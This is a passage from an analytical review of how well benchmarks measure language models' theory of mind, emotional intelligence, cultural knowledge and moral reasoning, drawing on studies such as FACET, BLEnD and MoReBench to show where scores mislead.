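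Some problems with theory-of-mind tests predate their use on language models. Wang and colleagues cite a review of 220 measures of children's theory of mind, in which 75.5% focused solely on beliefs and only 20.2% came with information about validity or reliability. People can pass some of the classic tests by recognising patterns, without thinking about anyone's mental state, and models have far more patterns to draw on.

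Adapting a test to text can also change what it measures. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues) covers 46 kinds of task with more than 8,000 questions in two languages. One task comes from a 1995 experiment in which toddlers watched an adult try and fail to do something with an object, then completed the action themselves. They had never seen it succeed, so completing it showed that they had grasped the adult's intention. A language model reads a description of the failed attempt, and the description may make the intention obvious.

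Wang and colleagues want tests that start from what users need in a conversation and include their preferences and experiences. A good test for the daughter would then measure whether the model understood her well enough to help, which she can judge better than the person who wrote the answer key.

A critic could reply that only behaviour matters. We can't observe other people's thoughts either, and we credit them with understanding because of what they say and do. If a model consistently writes good messages for a daughter to send to her estranged mother, it makes little difference to the daughter whether it has a causal model of minds or a large collection of habits.

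This is right, but it doesn't make the story tests reliable. Ullman's transparent bag and the Yale comparison also test behaviour, and they show that a model can do well on one set of questions and badly on another that requires the same understanding. The mechanism matters to the daughter because it affects whether the model will still do well when her situation differs from the usual ones.

### How much a score can tell us

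*Jev-ToM* (2026) offers a small check on whether theory-of-mind tests agree with one another. It ran nine of them on 12 models, including several that choose from a list of options instead of writing text. One of these, Jev-1.13, beat another, Valen, on eight of the nine tests, including ToMBench (76.7 to 46.0). But Valen won on SimpleToM (75.1 to 59.1), which tests whether models can apply what they infer. The tests clearly have something in common, though this comparison covers only two unusual models. Someone who needed a model to apply its inferences would have chosen the wrong one by relying on ToMBench.

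The scores show that models have improved a great deal since 2023 at working out who knows what in a written story or conversation, and lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the rise in FANToM's strict score. *ZenGen* reports that the best models now reach at least 90% on about half of the measures in ToMBench, so the test no longer distinguishes well between them. A low score is still useful, because a model that can't follow a short story about a misunderstanding is unlikely to sort out a real one.

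A high score on a theory-of-mind test doesn't show that the model will consider the mother's beliefs when nobody asks about them, or that it will use them in the message it writes. To test this, a developer could give the model several versions of the daughter's request that differ only in what the mother knows, and check whether the drafts change in the right way.

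## Whether emotion tests measure skill with people's emotions

Noticing that a friend is hurt, understanding why, and finding something helpful to say are separate skills, but researchers often combine them into one score for "emotional intelligence". The examples below come from FACET, a test with 480 items in English and Chinese that Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*.

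| Skill | Situation | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling an emotion | A newcomer's colleagues fall silent when they see them coming, and the newcomer feels like drifting waterweed | Pick the feeling from a list of 62 | Must match the experts' label, loneliness |
| Understanding causes and consequences | Lucy, 18, walks in as her brother's classmates laugh at an old video of her doing a "princess show" | Predict what she will feel, from the same list | Must match shame or embarrassment |
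| Responding | A husband comes home at ten, without a gift, to the anniversary dinner his wife has cooked | Write a reply to the wife | An LLM judge compares it with another model's reply |

Even the third task stops after one reply. In a conversation, the wife could answer that she is more worried about the marriage than hurt, and a good listener would adjust their response.

### Models against people

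*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports how six models scored on five tests that psychologists had written for people. ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each took every test ten times. They averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people, and every model scored above the human average on every test.

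| Test | Task | Basis of the answer key | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | Experts' judgement | 52% | 78% |
| STEU | Choose the emotion a situation would cause, or the cause of an emotion | A theory linking emotions to how people judge events | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions in a longer story | Theory and data on the signs of each emotion | 67% | 85% |
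| GECo Regulation | Choose two thoughts you would have after a setback at work | Research on helpful and harmful coping | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | Choose what you would do about a colleague's or client's emotion | A theory of conflict management | 45% | 75% |

The human scores come from the studies that first validated the tests, whose participants were Australian undergraduates, online workers, and university students and staff. A different group might do better. When Schlegel and colleagues later gave GECo Management to 97 British and American adults, the adults averaged 54%, still far below the models' scores.

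The comparison between people and models is least fair on GECo Regulation. In one item, your boss complains that you neglected other work while finishing an important project, and you pick the two of four thoughts you would most likely have. Two are helpful and two are harmful, and each helpful one earns half a point. Random choices would average 50%, so people barely beat guessing. They may have honestly reported harmful thoughts, such as that the boss is always unfair. A model has no boss and can pick the helpful thoughts, so the test may be comparing people's habits with models' knowledge of which thoughts help. That doesn't explain the gap on STEM, where the task is to find the most effective action.

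Memorisation could also have helped the models, because the full item lists for STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends are online. It probably isn't the main explanation, since they did just as well on the GECo Regulation items, which are copyrighted.

The team also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test, and gave the old and new versions to 467 people. Average scores were almost identical, at 62% and 63%, but only because large differences on individual tests cancelled out. The new STEM was far too easy (93%, against 69% for a short form of the original), and the new GEMOK-Blends was much harder than the old one (47% against 68%). Scores on the two versions correlated at 0.46. ChatGPT-4 could evidently write questions that look like the originals, but its tests would need a lot of editing.

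Schlegel and colleagues concluded that the models' answers were consistent with accurate knowledge of emotions and how to manage them, which they call cognitive empathy. They did not claim that models feel anything, and they warned that real conversations are more ambiguous than test items and that the tests reflect Western norms. But they also wrote that systems like ChatGPT-4 can reliably perform at their best in every interaction. Their data can't support this, because the study didn't test any model in an interaction with a person.

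### When the model has to write the reply

Lv and colleagues tested nine models from 2025 on both kinds of task. FACET's perception items cover openly expressed and hidden emotions. Its cognition items cover predicting emotions, choosing a socially suitable response, and rating suicide risk from 1 to 5. Its interaction items require a written reply, which the judge compares with a rival's on five qualities: matching the user's tone, showing understanding, drawing out feelings, helping the user cope, and sounding natural.

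| Model | Fixed answers, English | Replies, English | Fixed answers, Chinese | Replies, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 1,041 | 64.3% | 1,088 |
| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 949 | 63.0% | 825 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 1,079 | 57.6% | 994 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 49.7% | 1,080 | 54.2% | 1,252 |
| Grok 4 | 47.1% | 1,089 | 57.5% | 975 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.9% | 1,263 | 51.8% | 1,214 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.0% | 1,164 | 55.9% | 1,054 |
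| GLM-4.5 | 43.7% | 1,150 | 46.7% | 997 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.8% | 891 | 47.1% | 996 |

GPT-5 came second on the fixed answers in both English and Chinese, but eighth on replies in English and last on replies in Chinese. Kimi K2 came sixth on the fixed answers in English but wrote the best replies.

The models rank similarly on perception and cognition, with correlations of 0.87 in English and 0.95 in Chinese. Neither ranking predicts the quality of replies, with correlations between −0.25 and −0.35. With only nine models, those negative correlations could easily be chance, but a strong positive relationship is unlikely. The results therefore show two clusters, with perception and cognition in one and replies in the other, rather than the three fragments of the paper's title. Perception and cognition are scored against experts' labels and replies by an LLM judge, so some of the split may come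 from the scoring method.

GPT-5's style seems to explain much of its poor result. In the anniversary example, it briefly acknowledged the wife's feelings and then offered communication frameworks and a list of options. Doubao wrote about how it must have felt to force a smile through dinner. The judge followed psychologists' criteria, which favour warmth and penalise long or formulaic replies. GPT-5 still had the second-highest rating in English for helping users cope. A user who wants comfort might agree with the judge, but the daughter who asked for a draft message might prefer GPT-5.

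The single scores hide other large differences. Gemini scored 77.2% on grading suicide risk in Chinese, while GLM-4.5 scored 33.9%. Most models tended to overestimate the danger when the signals conflicted, such as when someone complained about work stress but looked forward to a holiday.

### Whether each feeling has one right name

Using an answer key with one label means assuming that a remark or situation goes with one emotion. Psychologists disagree about whether it does. A long-standing view associated with Paul Ekman holds that people everywhere share a few basic emotions, such as anger and fear, each with a typical expression. Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion holds that people construct emotions from concepts they learn in their culture. A scowl can mean anger or concentration, and "I'm fine" can mean many things. If Barrett is right, the answer key to a labelling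 test mostly records what the annotators agreed on.

In one FACET item, a wife catches her husband deleting his messages with an ex-girlfriend. She remarks that he and his ex are chatting so happily, and offers to leave him to it. The experts' label is dissatisfaction or anger. Resentment, annoyance and jealousy are also among the 62 labels and seem possible, but exact matching gives them no credit.

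All nine models also did worse at recognising hidden emotions in English than in Chinese. On the same scenarios, GPT-5 scored 57.6% in Chinese and 31.9% in English. Several of these models come from American companies and presumably read English at least as well as Chinese. The emotion labels may be the cause, because the team chose them partly for their relevance to Chinese. The team checked the English scenarios by translating them back into Chinese, but two languages can categorise the same feelings differently even when the story is translated accurately.

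Choosing a response involves even more judgement. In one FACET item, a bride asks the best man, who saw the groom misbehaving at the bachelor party, whether he noticed anything unusual. The experts' answer is that he should advise her to postpone the wedding if she has serious doubts. Suggesting that she talk to the groom counts as wrong, though many sensible people would do that.

A defender of these tests can reply that a listener needs to know the consensus. Nobody has direct access to another person's feelings, and people can communicate because they mostly understand words in the same way. If nine out of ten readers would hear anger in the daughter's draft, she needs to know that before she sends it, whatever anger actually is. This is a good defence of tests that measure how well a model predicts a typical reader's reaction, but the consensus has to come from people like that reader,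 and a panel of psychologists may not provide it.

It also works less well for understanding a particular person. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 American adults held 200 conversations with language models and tagged their own emotions as they went, using 20 words such as "jittery" and "nervous". Eleven other models then read the conversations and predicted the tags. They got partial credit for words close to the right one in pleasantness and intensity, but the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still scored only 0.278 out of 1. Predictions were worse for participants with a mental health diagnosis, though the two groups compared had only five and six people.

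Human onlookers also found the conversations hard to judge. In a small pilot covering seven conversations, three people predicted which of two replies the participant had preferred. They were right between 50% and 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. A listener may learn more about what a particular user feels by asking her than by relying on what most people would feel.

### Language models as judges

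The first version of EQ-Bench had 60 questions with fixed answers, in which models rated how strongly the characters in a dialogue felt various emotions. Paech (2023) reported that scores correlated at 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, which suggested that the two tests might measure similar things.

The current version, EQ-Bench 3, uses role-plays over several turns, on subjects such as a quarrel between partners or a dispute at work. Claude Sonnet 3.7 compares two models' responses on eight qualities, including empathy, insight, and whether the response supports or challenges the user as the scene requires. A formula turns the wins and losses into ratings. On the usual Elo scale, borrowed from chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

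P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons. FACET's ratings don't convert so neatly, because its system gives extra weight to emphatic wins. Doubao's lead of 427 points over GPT-5 in Chinese would normally mean that GPT-5 won 8% of the time, but it won 35%, leaving out draws.

The EQ-Bench leaderboard gives a confidence interval for each rating. A narrow interval shows that the judge's choices produce a stable ranking, but most people might still choose differently.

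Lv and colleagues had three psychology experts label replies to 75 questions and compared their labels with those of seven candidate model judges. Overall agreement with the experts was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.67 for GPT-5 and 0.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agreement was weakest on how natural a reply sounded, where Gemini reached 0.57 and the other candidates 0.33 to 0.43. The team therefore chose Gemini as the judge, although it was also one of the models being tested. Gemini ranked third in Chinese and seventh in English, so any favouritism wasn't enough to put it first. But naturalness was also one of the two qualities that separated the models most, so the rankings depend heavily on the quality that the experts and candidate judges agreed on least.

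In *AttuneBench*, Mistral Large acted as judge and marked the replies each model drafted. Its marks correlated at no more than 0.25 with any other measure. Three models got higher marks when they could write out their reasoning, but they got no better at predicting which reply a participant preferred. Writing a reply and predicting a preference are different tasks, so this doesn't prove the judge wrong, but it does mean that a developer can't use the judge's marks as a substitute for asking users.

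The same problem seems to occur with speech. *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* compared AI judges of synthetic voices with trained human raters and found the closest agreement on questions with clear, verifiable answers, where an LLM judge is least necessary.

### What a high score supports

A high score on tests like those in Schlegel and colleagues' study is good evidence that a model knows which feelings usually follow which events and what psychologists recommend doing about them. Someone could reasonably use such a model to explain why a mother might go quiet after an argument, or to draft questions for a psychology course. But the score is poor evidence of how the model will reply to an upset user, since GPT-5 did well on questions with fixed answers and badly when writing replies.

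A high rating from an LLM judge is evidence that the replies are good, but only by the judge's standards. Anyone relying on the rating should read the criteria and some of the replies to check that the judge rewards a style their users would want.

Predicting what users prefer is closer to the skill a chatbot needs, but a single score can mislead here too. Claude Opus 4.7 led *AttuneBench* at predicting which of two replies a participant preferred, at 64.6%, but came last on yes-or-no questions about how participants wanted the model to behave. One of the replies in each set was the participant's own rewrite, so part of the skill may be guessing that people like their own words. Lubrano and colleagues state that a high score does not show that a model is safe for vulnerable people.

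Preference is also an awkward standard for judging advice. The daughter may well prefer the reply that takes her side, even if it makes the quarrel worse.

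## Whether cultural tests measure more than facts about countries

A culturally competent model would adapt the daughter's message to her family's culture and question its own assumptions, such as that a frank talk is the best way to end a quarrel. Most cultural tests check only whether the model knows facts about a country's food, holidays and customs, or whether its opinions match the average answers in a national survey.

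One factual question used to test models is "What is the most common snack for school children in the U.S.?", which researchers have adapted for Australia and many other places. A model can answer it correctly for every country and still give every user the same advice. A typical survey question is whether greater respect for authority would be a good or a bad thing. If 70% of people in a country say it would be good, a model that agrees matches the majority but will misjudge the other 30%, who may include the person the model is advising. Neither question tests how the model uses its answer when it gives advice.

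### The culture in a general exam

Even exams that aren't meant to test cultural knowledge often require it. Developers often translate MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, to test models in other languages. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators check 2,850 of its questions, 50 from each of 57 subjects, for *Global MMLU*. The annotators marked 28% as requiring knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect of English.

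Most of the marked questions, which make up 28% of the sample, are about geography. Among the questions tied to a region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. About 45% of the marked questions, or one in eight across the sample, involve cultural knowledge, alone or combined with something else. Annotators labelled 86.5% of these Western, 4% South Asian and 1.1% African, and nearly three-quarters of the Western ones were about the United States. The share of marked questions ranged from about 3% in science and mathematics to 68% in the humanities. It was 100% for one set of moral questions, because the instructions ask about moral standards in the US.

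A high score on MMLU in Swahili therefore partly measures knowledge about America, expressed in Swahili. Singh and colleagues also report that the ranking of 14 models changed more on the marked questions (an average of 5.7 rank changes) than on the rest (3.4). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they compared both rankings with the ranking on the whole sample. The unmarked questions make up 72% of that sample, so their ranking was bound to be closer to it.

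### Everyday knowledge

To test what models know about everyday life outside the West, researchers have to ask people who live there. For *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), native speakers from 16 countries and regions wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The team kept 500 that made sense everywhere, and five people from each place answered them. The models of the time averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic.

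Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, extended the benchmark to 33 language-culture pairs. They gave the short-answer questions for the new places to GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, and counted an answer as right if it matched one local people had given.

| Place | Local language | Score in the local language | Score in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | French | 78.6% | 67.4% |
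| Japan | Japanese | 66.4% | 54.0% |
| Egypt | Arabic | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| Ecuador | Spanish | 53.2% | 61.2% |
| Basque Country | Basque | 46.0% | 53.6% |
| Ireland | Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% |
| Sri Lanka | Tamil | 38.6% | 47.4% |
| Morocco | Arabic | 31.2% | 43.4% |

The highest score was 85.2%, for Singapore in English. As in 2024, the model mostly did better in the local language if that language is common online, and better in English if it isn't. GPT-4.1 evidently knows more about life in Ireland than it can express in Irish, so a cultural test can easily end up measuring language ability instead. Morocco has the lowest score in English too, so language can't fully explain its low scores.

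A model that scores 60% may also have given reasonable answers to some of the other 40% of questions. Ousidhoum and colleagues used exact matching, after removing differences such as accents and word endings, because they didn't want "cake" to count as "croissant". This penalises good answers that nobody on the panel gave. People from the same place also often disagree. In the original BLEnD, the most popular answer to a question averaged only 3.16 votes out of five.

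According to *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), CulturalBench, another test of cultural knowledge, avoids this problem by requiring at least four of five annotators to agree. That makes its 1,696 questions easier to score, but it removes the customs that people within a culture argue about. BLEnD has a similar gap. Its question writers were told to avoid stereotypes, such as "Who usually does the house chores in [region X]?" The rule is sensible, but much family conflict is about who owes what to whom, and a test made this way will contain little of it.

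In the multiple-choice version of BLEnD, each question's four options come from four different countries, and the correct one is the answer that local people gave most often. A model can therefore pass by matching each custom to the country it is best known for, which is close to stereotyping.

### Giving models a values survey

Other researchers give models the questionnaires that social scientists use to compare countries, and report which country each model resembles. The comparison only works if the model gives roughly the same answers when the questionnaire's layout changes.

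*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested this on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had already answered.

1. They put each question to the model with the options running from, say, "very important" to "not at all important", and then in the reverse order.
2. They had the model reply with only the number of its choice, and then with the full text.
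3. They converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the model's answers moved when only the format changed.
4. They compared this movement with the spread between countries, which had a standard deviation of 0.114.

Reversing a list of options often shifted a model by more than 0.114, the typical distance between one country and the average of all 15.

Khan and colleagues also examined an earlier claim that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality, ranking Pakistan above China and China above the United States. That claim came from tests that made the model choose between two options. When Khan and colleagues offered a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added a fifth option for "no preference", it chose that option every time, for every pair of 11 countries. This doesn't prove that the model is impartial, since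 a forced choice may reveal a slight preference that a neutral option hides, but a slight preference is a much weaker claim than a ranking of human lives.

They also told models to answer as people from a given country would. The models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other, or 1.94 times with a prompt tuned for the purpose. That comparison seems unfair, because national figures are averages over many people, which pulls them towards each other, whereas a model picks one option per question. A single human respondent would probably look like an outlier too. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) supports the general conclusion in another way. It found that the profiles models produced for different countries were all bunched near the middle of the scale, unlike the real ones.

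The most detailed recent study is by Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They used ten survey questions that place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a well-known chart with two axes. One runs from concern with survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. Twelve models answered each question under 30 different instructions, made up of ten wordings in each of three tones (neutral, friendly and combative). For each model and question, the team calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

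NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) ÷ σ_culture

Here σ_seed is how much the answer varies when the same prompt is repeated, σ_prompt is how much it varies across the 30 instructions, and σ_culture is how much the models differ. If the first two are each 0.6 and the third is 1.0, the ratio is 1.2, so the noise is larger than the difference the test is supposed to detect.

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. That share would be lower under the usual formula for combining independent sources of noise, which accounts for their partly cancelling out and would turn the 1.2 in the example into 0.85. However, the team could measure only part of the random variation in the commercial models, which makes those models look steadier than they are. A change of tone alone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other, but hardly moved another,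 Qwen2.5-3B.

The one broad finding that survived is that all ten models Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including the Chinese ones, fell in its self-expressive half. They couldn't place the other two because Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused to answer one on national pride. Cultures differ most on questions like these, so safety training can remove the answers needed to place a model. Nguyen and Ahmad asked everything in English, and the Arabic and Chinese models might have answered differently in their own languages.

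Didenko and colleagues make the best case that such measurements are still useful. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 224 short scenarios with two acceptable choices and no answer key, had three experts screen them, and scored 20 models on how often they took the more secular or more emancipative option (the one favouring personal freedom and equality). The scores depended heavily on the model's role, as models took that option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour but 57% when acting on a user's behalf. Yet the models' ranking was more stable across roles, topics, two languages and two randomness settings than chance would produce. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in all four roles, though some models in the middle moved by as many as 14 places.

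Part of this stability could come from the order of the options, which the main run never swapped. In 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could tell the options apart, the secular or emancipative one came second. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look secular in every role and on every topic. A pilot study found no large effect of order, but the team no longer has the pilot's details.

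So a developer can say with some confidence that one model makes more secular choices than another on a particular test. To say that a model has the values of Sweden, the developer would need the model's position on the human scale to stay fixed, and these studies show that it changes with the test's format. Jeripity Venkata rated the advice models actually gave, so his finding that it is more individualist than local people's survey answers avoids the problem of questionnaire layout. The comparison still depends on ratings of advice and survey answers belonging on the same scale.

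### When culture changes what someone means

Culture also affects the answers to other social tests. In the Sally-Anne test of false belief, the correct answer is that Sally will look in the basket, whatever the country. But a silence after a quarrel or a lowered gaze can mean different things in different places. ToMBench has Chinese and English versions, but most of it tests reasoning that should hold in both languages.

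Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?*, tried to test cultural knowledge and theory of mind together, using models that can read images. They chose 394 pictures of rituals, celebrations and other social scenes from around the world. GPT-4.1 wrote multiple-choice questions about what the people in the pictures felt, believed or intended. Two annotators with a background in cultural studies checked the questions, leaving 5,095. People got 98% of a sample right. The best of ten small open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, got 94%. Questions about false beliefs were the hardest, with scores from 19% to 83%.

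The team then tested models without the pictures. On the questions from one of the three image collections, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 95.7% with the pictures and 94.6% without them. In one example, the model has to choose whether a group of children feel disappointment, nervousness, confusion or happiness. A person can't know without the picture, but three models all chose happiness, the expected answer. The annotators had removed anything that showed people in an undignified light, so the right answers tended to be pleasant, and a model could do well by always picking the nicest option.

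The high scores are therefore poor evidence that these models can read people from other cultures. The differences between countries are no more reliable. One model scored 70–75% on Argentina and Russia, while several scored nearly 100% on Colombia and France, but this comparison used only 83 pictures from a collection covering 30 countries.

There is even less evidence on emotion. Lv and colleagues used Chinese and English as stand-ins for cultures where people leave more unsaid and cultures where they are more explicit. In one of their scenarios, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without saying why, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models interpreted the reply as hurt in both languages, whereas the experts labelled it aversion or dissatisfaction. But translating a scenario doesn't show how people in an American office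 would interpret the exchange, and the English version appears to use the Chinese experts' answers. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists a limited grasp of cultural variation in emotion among models' weaknesses, but cites only one study for this, from 2023.

A better test would show the same scene to panels in several places, let each write its own answer key, and keep the scenes on which the panels disagree. A model would then have to change its answer with the setting, and could no longer score well by always choosing the nicest option.

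### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

Nearly all of these tests sort people by country, and many researchers object to that. Al Nazi and colleagues warn that it can reduce a culture to a few fixed traits, even though gestures and norms vary by region and group. In Singapore, for example, GPT-4.1 scored 85.2% in English, 80.8% in Mandarin, 76.6% in Malay and 65.2% in Tamil. Separate panels answered in each language, so the gaps may reflect the model's command of the languages, real differences between the communities, or both.

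National averages of values are also hard to compare because the same survey score may not mean the same thing in two countries. Didenko and colleagues describe a dispute about the index of emancipative values, which their test adapts. One analysis found that only the index's questions on personal choice, such as abortion, were comparable across countries. Christian Welzel, who created the index, replies that critics demand stricter comparability than such research needs.

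Testing by country is practical because governments and pollsters collect figures that way, and school systems, public holidays and many laws are national too. Borders can matter even when the language is the same. GPT-4's scores on BLEnD, for example, differed by 32 points between North and South Korea. Without national labels, researchers could have missed how little models knew about Ethiopia. Researchers can also test regions within countries when they have the people to do it, as BLEnD does with West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria.

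This is a good argument for using countries to find out what a model doesn't know, but a much weaker one for using them to decide how to treat a particular user, because nationality gives at most a first guess about that person. If the daughter mentions that she is from Seoul and that her family argues openly, the model should give more weight to what she says about her family than to where she is from, but none of these benchmarks tests whether it does.

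## Whether moral tests can score reasoning when people disagree

Researchers have scored models' moral answers by matching them to a label, comparing them with people's survey answers, or grading the reasons the models give. Each method requires someone to decide what a good answer is, and thoughtful people disagree on many moral questions.

The best-known set of labelled questions is ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020 with the paper *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*. According to Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, tests like ETHICS often have a model predict whether people would find an action appropriate, or sort cases under concepts such as fairness. An answer counts as correct if it matches the label.

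Checking a model's verdicts against labels doesn't show how the model reached them. Kilov and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which models outscored people on ethics datasets while making basic moral errors that people rarely make. Rewording a question without changing its moral content could reverse a model's verdict. Labels may also pass on the outlook of the people who wrote them. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* cites evidence that the judgements of Delphi, a model trained on five sets of moral questions, favoured autonomy over community and divinity, in line with liberal Western views.

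Survey-based tests compare a model's answers with a range of human opinion instead of a label. *LLM Ethics Benchmark* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, along with questions from the World Values Survey. The model gives a rating from 0 to 5 and explains it, and the team compares its ratings with people's. The comparison measures how typical the model's views are, but typical views can be wrong. Kilov and colleagues argue by analogy that a program that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematics problems, including their common mistakes, would not be good at mathematics.

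The newest tests grade the reasons. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion describes one thing an answer should do or avoid, with a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important), and a second expert reviewed each list. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets. As the paper describes it, the score works like this:

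score = (weight of good points made + weight of faults avoided) ÷ total weight

### One dilemma scored three ways

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) quotes a *MoReBench* dilemma about a research leader who must decide whether to retract a high-profile paper. Nobody can reproduce the paper's results, but the evidence is inconclusive and the first author objects to retracting it.

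Suppose one model writes that the leader should not retract the paper yet. Because the evidence is inconclusive, it recommends publishing a warning now to protect people who rely on the paper and having an outside laboratory repeat the experiment. It also writes that retracting could lead to a defamation suit. Another model writes only "Retract it" and gives no reason.

| Scoring method | Standard | "Not yet", with reasons | "Retract it" |
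|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The key says "retract" | 0% | 100% |
| Survey | People average 2, where 0 is "keep the paper" and 5 is "retract it" | 1 point away, if the answer counts as 1 | 3 points away |
| Reasons | Four weighted criteria | 88% | 25% |

The label, the survey result and two of the criteria are invented. The invented criteria are considering the people who rely on the paper (+2) and advising the leader to hide the failed replications (−2). The real ones are discussing the legal consequences and explaining how they affect the reasoning (+1), and showing how the conclusion follows from the considerations (+3). The longer answer mentions a lawsuit without saying how it affects the decision, so it misses the +1 and scores 7 out of 8 (3 + 2 + 2). The short answer gets only the 2 points for not advising concealment.

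If the label said "do not retract", the results in the first row would reverse even though neither answer had changed. The criteria are meant to avoid this problem. To check, *MoReBench* had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, so the criteria did not noticeably favour either side.

The team then scored the reasoning that 14 models wrote before their final answers (or, for commercial models, usually a summary of it). On average, the models met 81% of the criteria on avoiding harmful or illegal advice but 48% of those on logic, which mostly concern how a model weighs one consideration against another.

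### Finding what matters without help

*MoReBench* describes each dilemma in a few paragraphs that make the moral problem obvious. Kilov and colleagues tested whether models notice a moral problem that nobody has pointed out, in two experiments with 12 dilemmas each. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 and members of the public answered the same questions. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs on each of five skills the team had identified.

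The first experiment used published dilemmas, including the famous one about Heinz, who cannot afford an overpriced drug that would save his dying wife. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five skills, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

For the second experiment, the team wrote new stories that buried the important facts among irrelevant ones. In one, a volunteer for a cat rescue visits a family that wants to adopt a cat. The story includes recent rain, a passing train and the volunteer's height. It also describes, without using the word "neglect", the family's three thin children with holes in their clothes. The volunteer's boss tells him to keep what he saw to himself. On stories like this, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered morally. The other three models did about as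 well as the public.

The difference was moderate. The team converted the paired comparisons into ratings that work like Elo ratings, but on a different scale. Claude had the worst result, 0.35 below the human answers, so it would win about 41% of comparisons with them. GPT-4o's best result in the first experiment was 0.33 above the human answers, so it would win about 58%.

The human answers were also better than average, because the team chose the best of several it had collected for each dilemma. The two experiments used different dilemmas and judges (mostly North Americans in the first and Britons in the second), so the irrelevant details may not explain the whole change. In the second experiment, professional philosophers did no better than the public. Philosophical training may not help with such cases, or untrained judges may be unable to tell when it does.

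Zhu and Lazar mention other reasons for doubt. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models' moral decisions show cognitive biases like people's, but stronger. Shaw and colleagues found in 2026 that unrelated emotional text could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Russo and colleagues found that models draw on a narrower range of values than people do when making moral judgements. If the daughter's values fell outside that range, the model might never raise the consideration she cares about most.

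### A second look at *MoReBench*

Zhu and Lazar re-examine the finding that leading models score poorly on *MoReBench*. Lazar also worked on the study by Kilov and colleagues, so the two papers aren't the work of opposing groups.

Their main objection is that the philosophers listed everything a good answer should include, while the models wrote an answer. Someone giving advice doesn't mention every consideration they can think of, so leaving one out doesn't prove they were unaware of it. Zhu and Lazar therefore had models write lists of criteria too, and reported three findings from the 500 public dilemmas.

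1. **Models' lists cover most of the philosophers' points.** On a sample of 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0% of the human criteria by weight, GPT-5.4 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.6%. Their ordinary answers scored between 68% and 72%. Four small models covered 81% to 86%, although their ordinary answers scored below 60%. The judge was GPT-oss-120b, which *MoReBench* had also used.
2. **Models add more points than they miss.** Zhu and Lazar looked for points that appeared on only one side, and counted them only if both a text-similarity measure and GPT-5.4 agreed. Over 100 dilemmas and 11 models, they found 5,748 points that only the model had made and 2,542 that only the philosopher had made, a ratio of 2.26. They chose dilemmas in which the philosophers seemed to have made the most points that models missed, so the ratio could be higher elsewhere.
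3. **Many of the philosophers' criteria are too narrow.** The instructions for *MoReBench* say that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the 11,450 human criteria did not, and rewrote them, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

One original criterion required an answer to say that refusing medication leaves the user's therapist without a clear way forward. Under the new version, an answer must cover the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on treatment options. This seems fairer, since a good answer could easily leave out the therapist's point of view.

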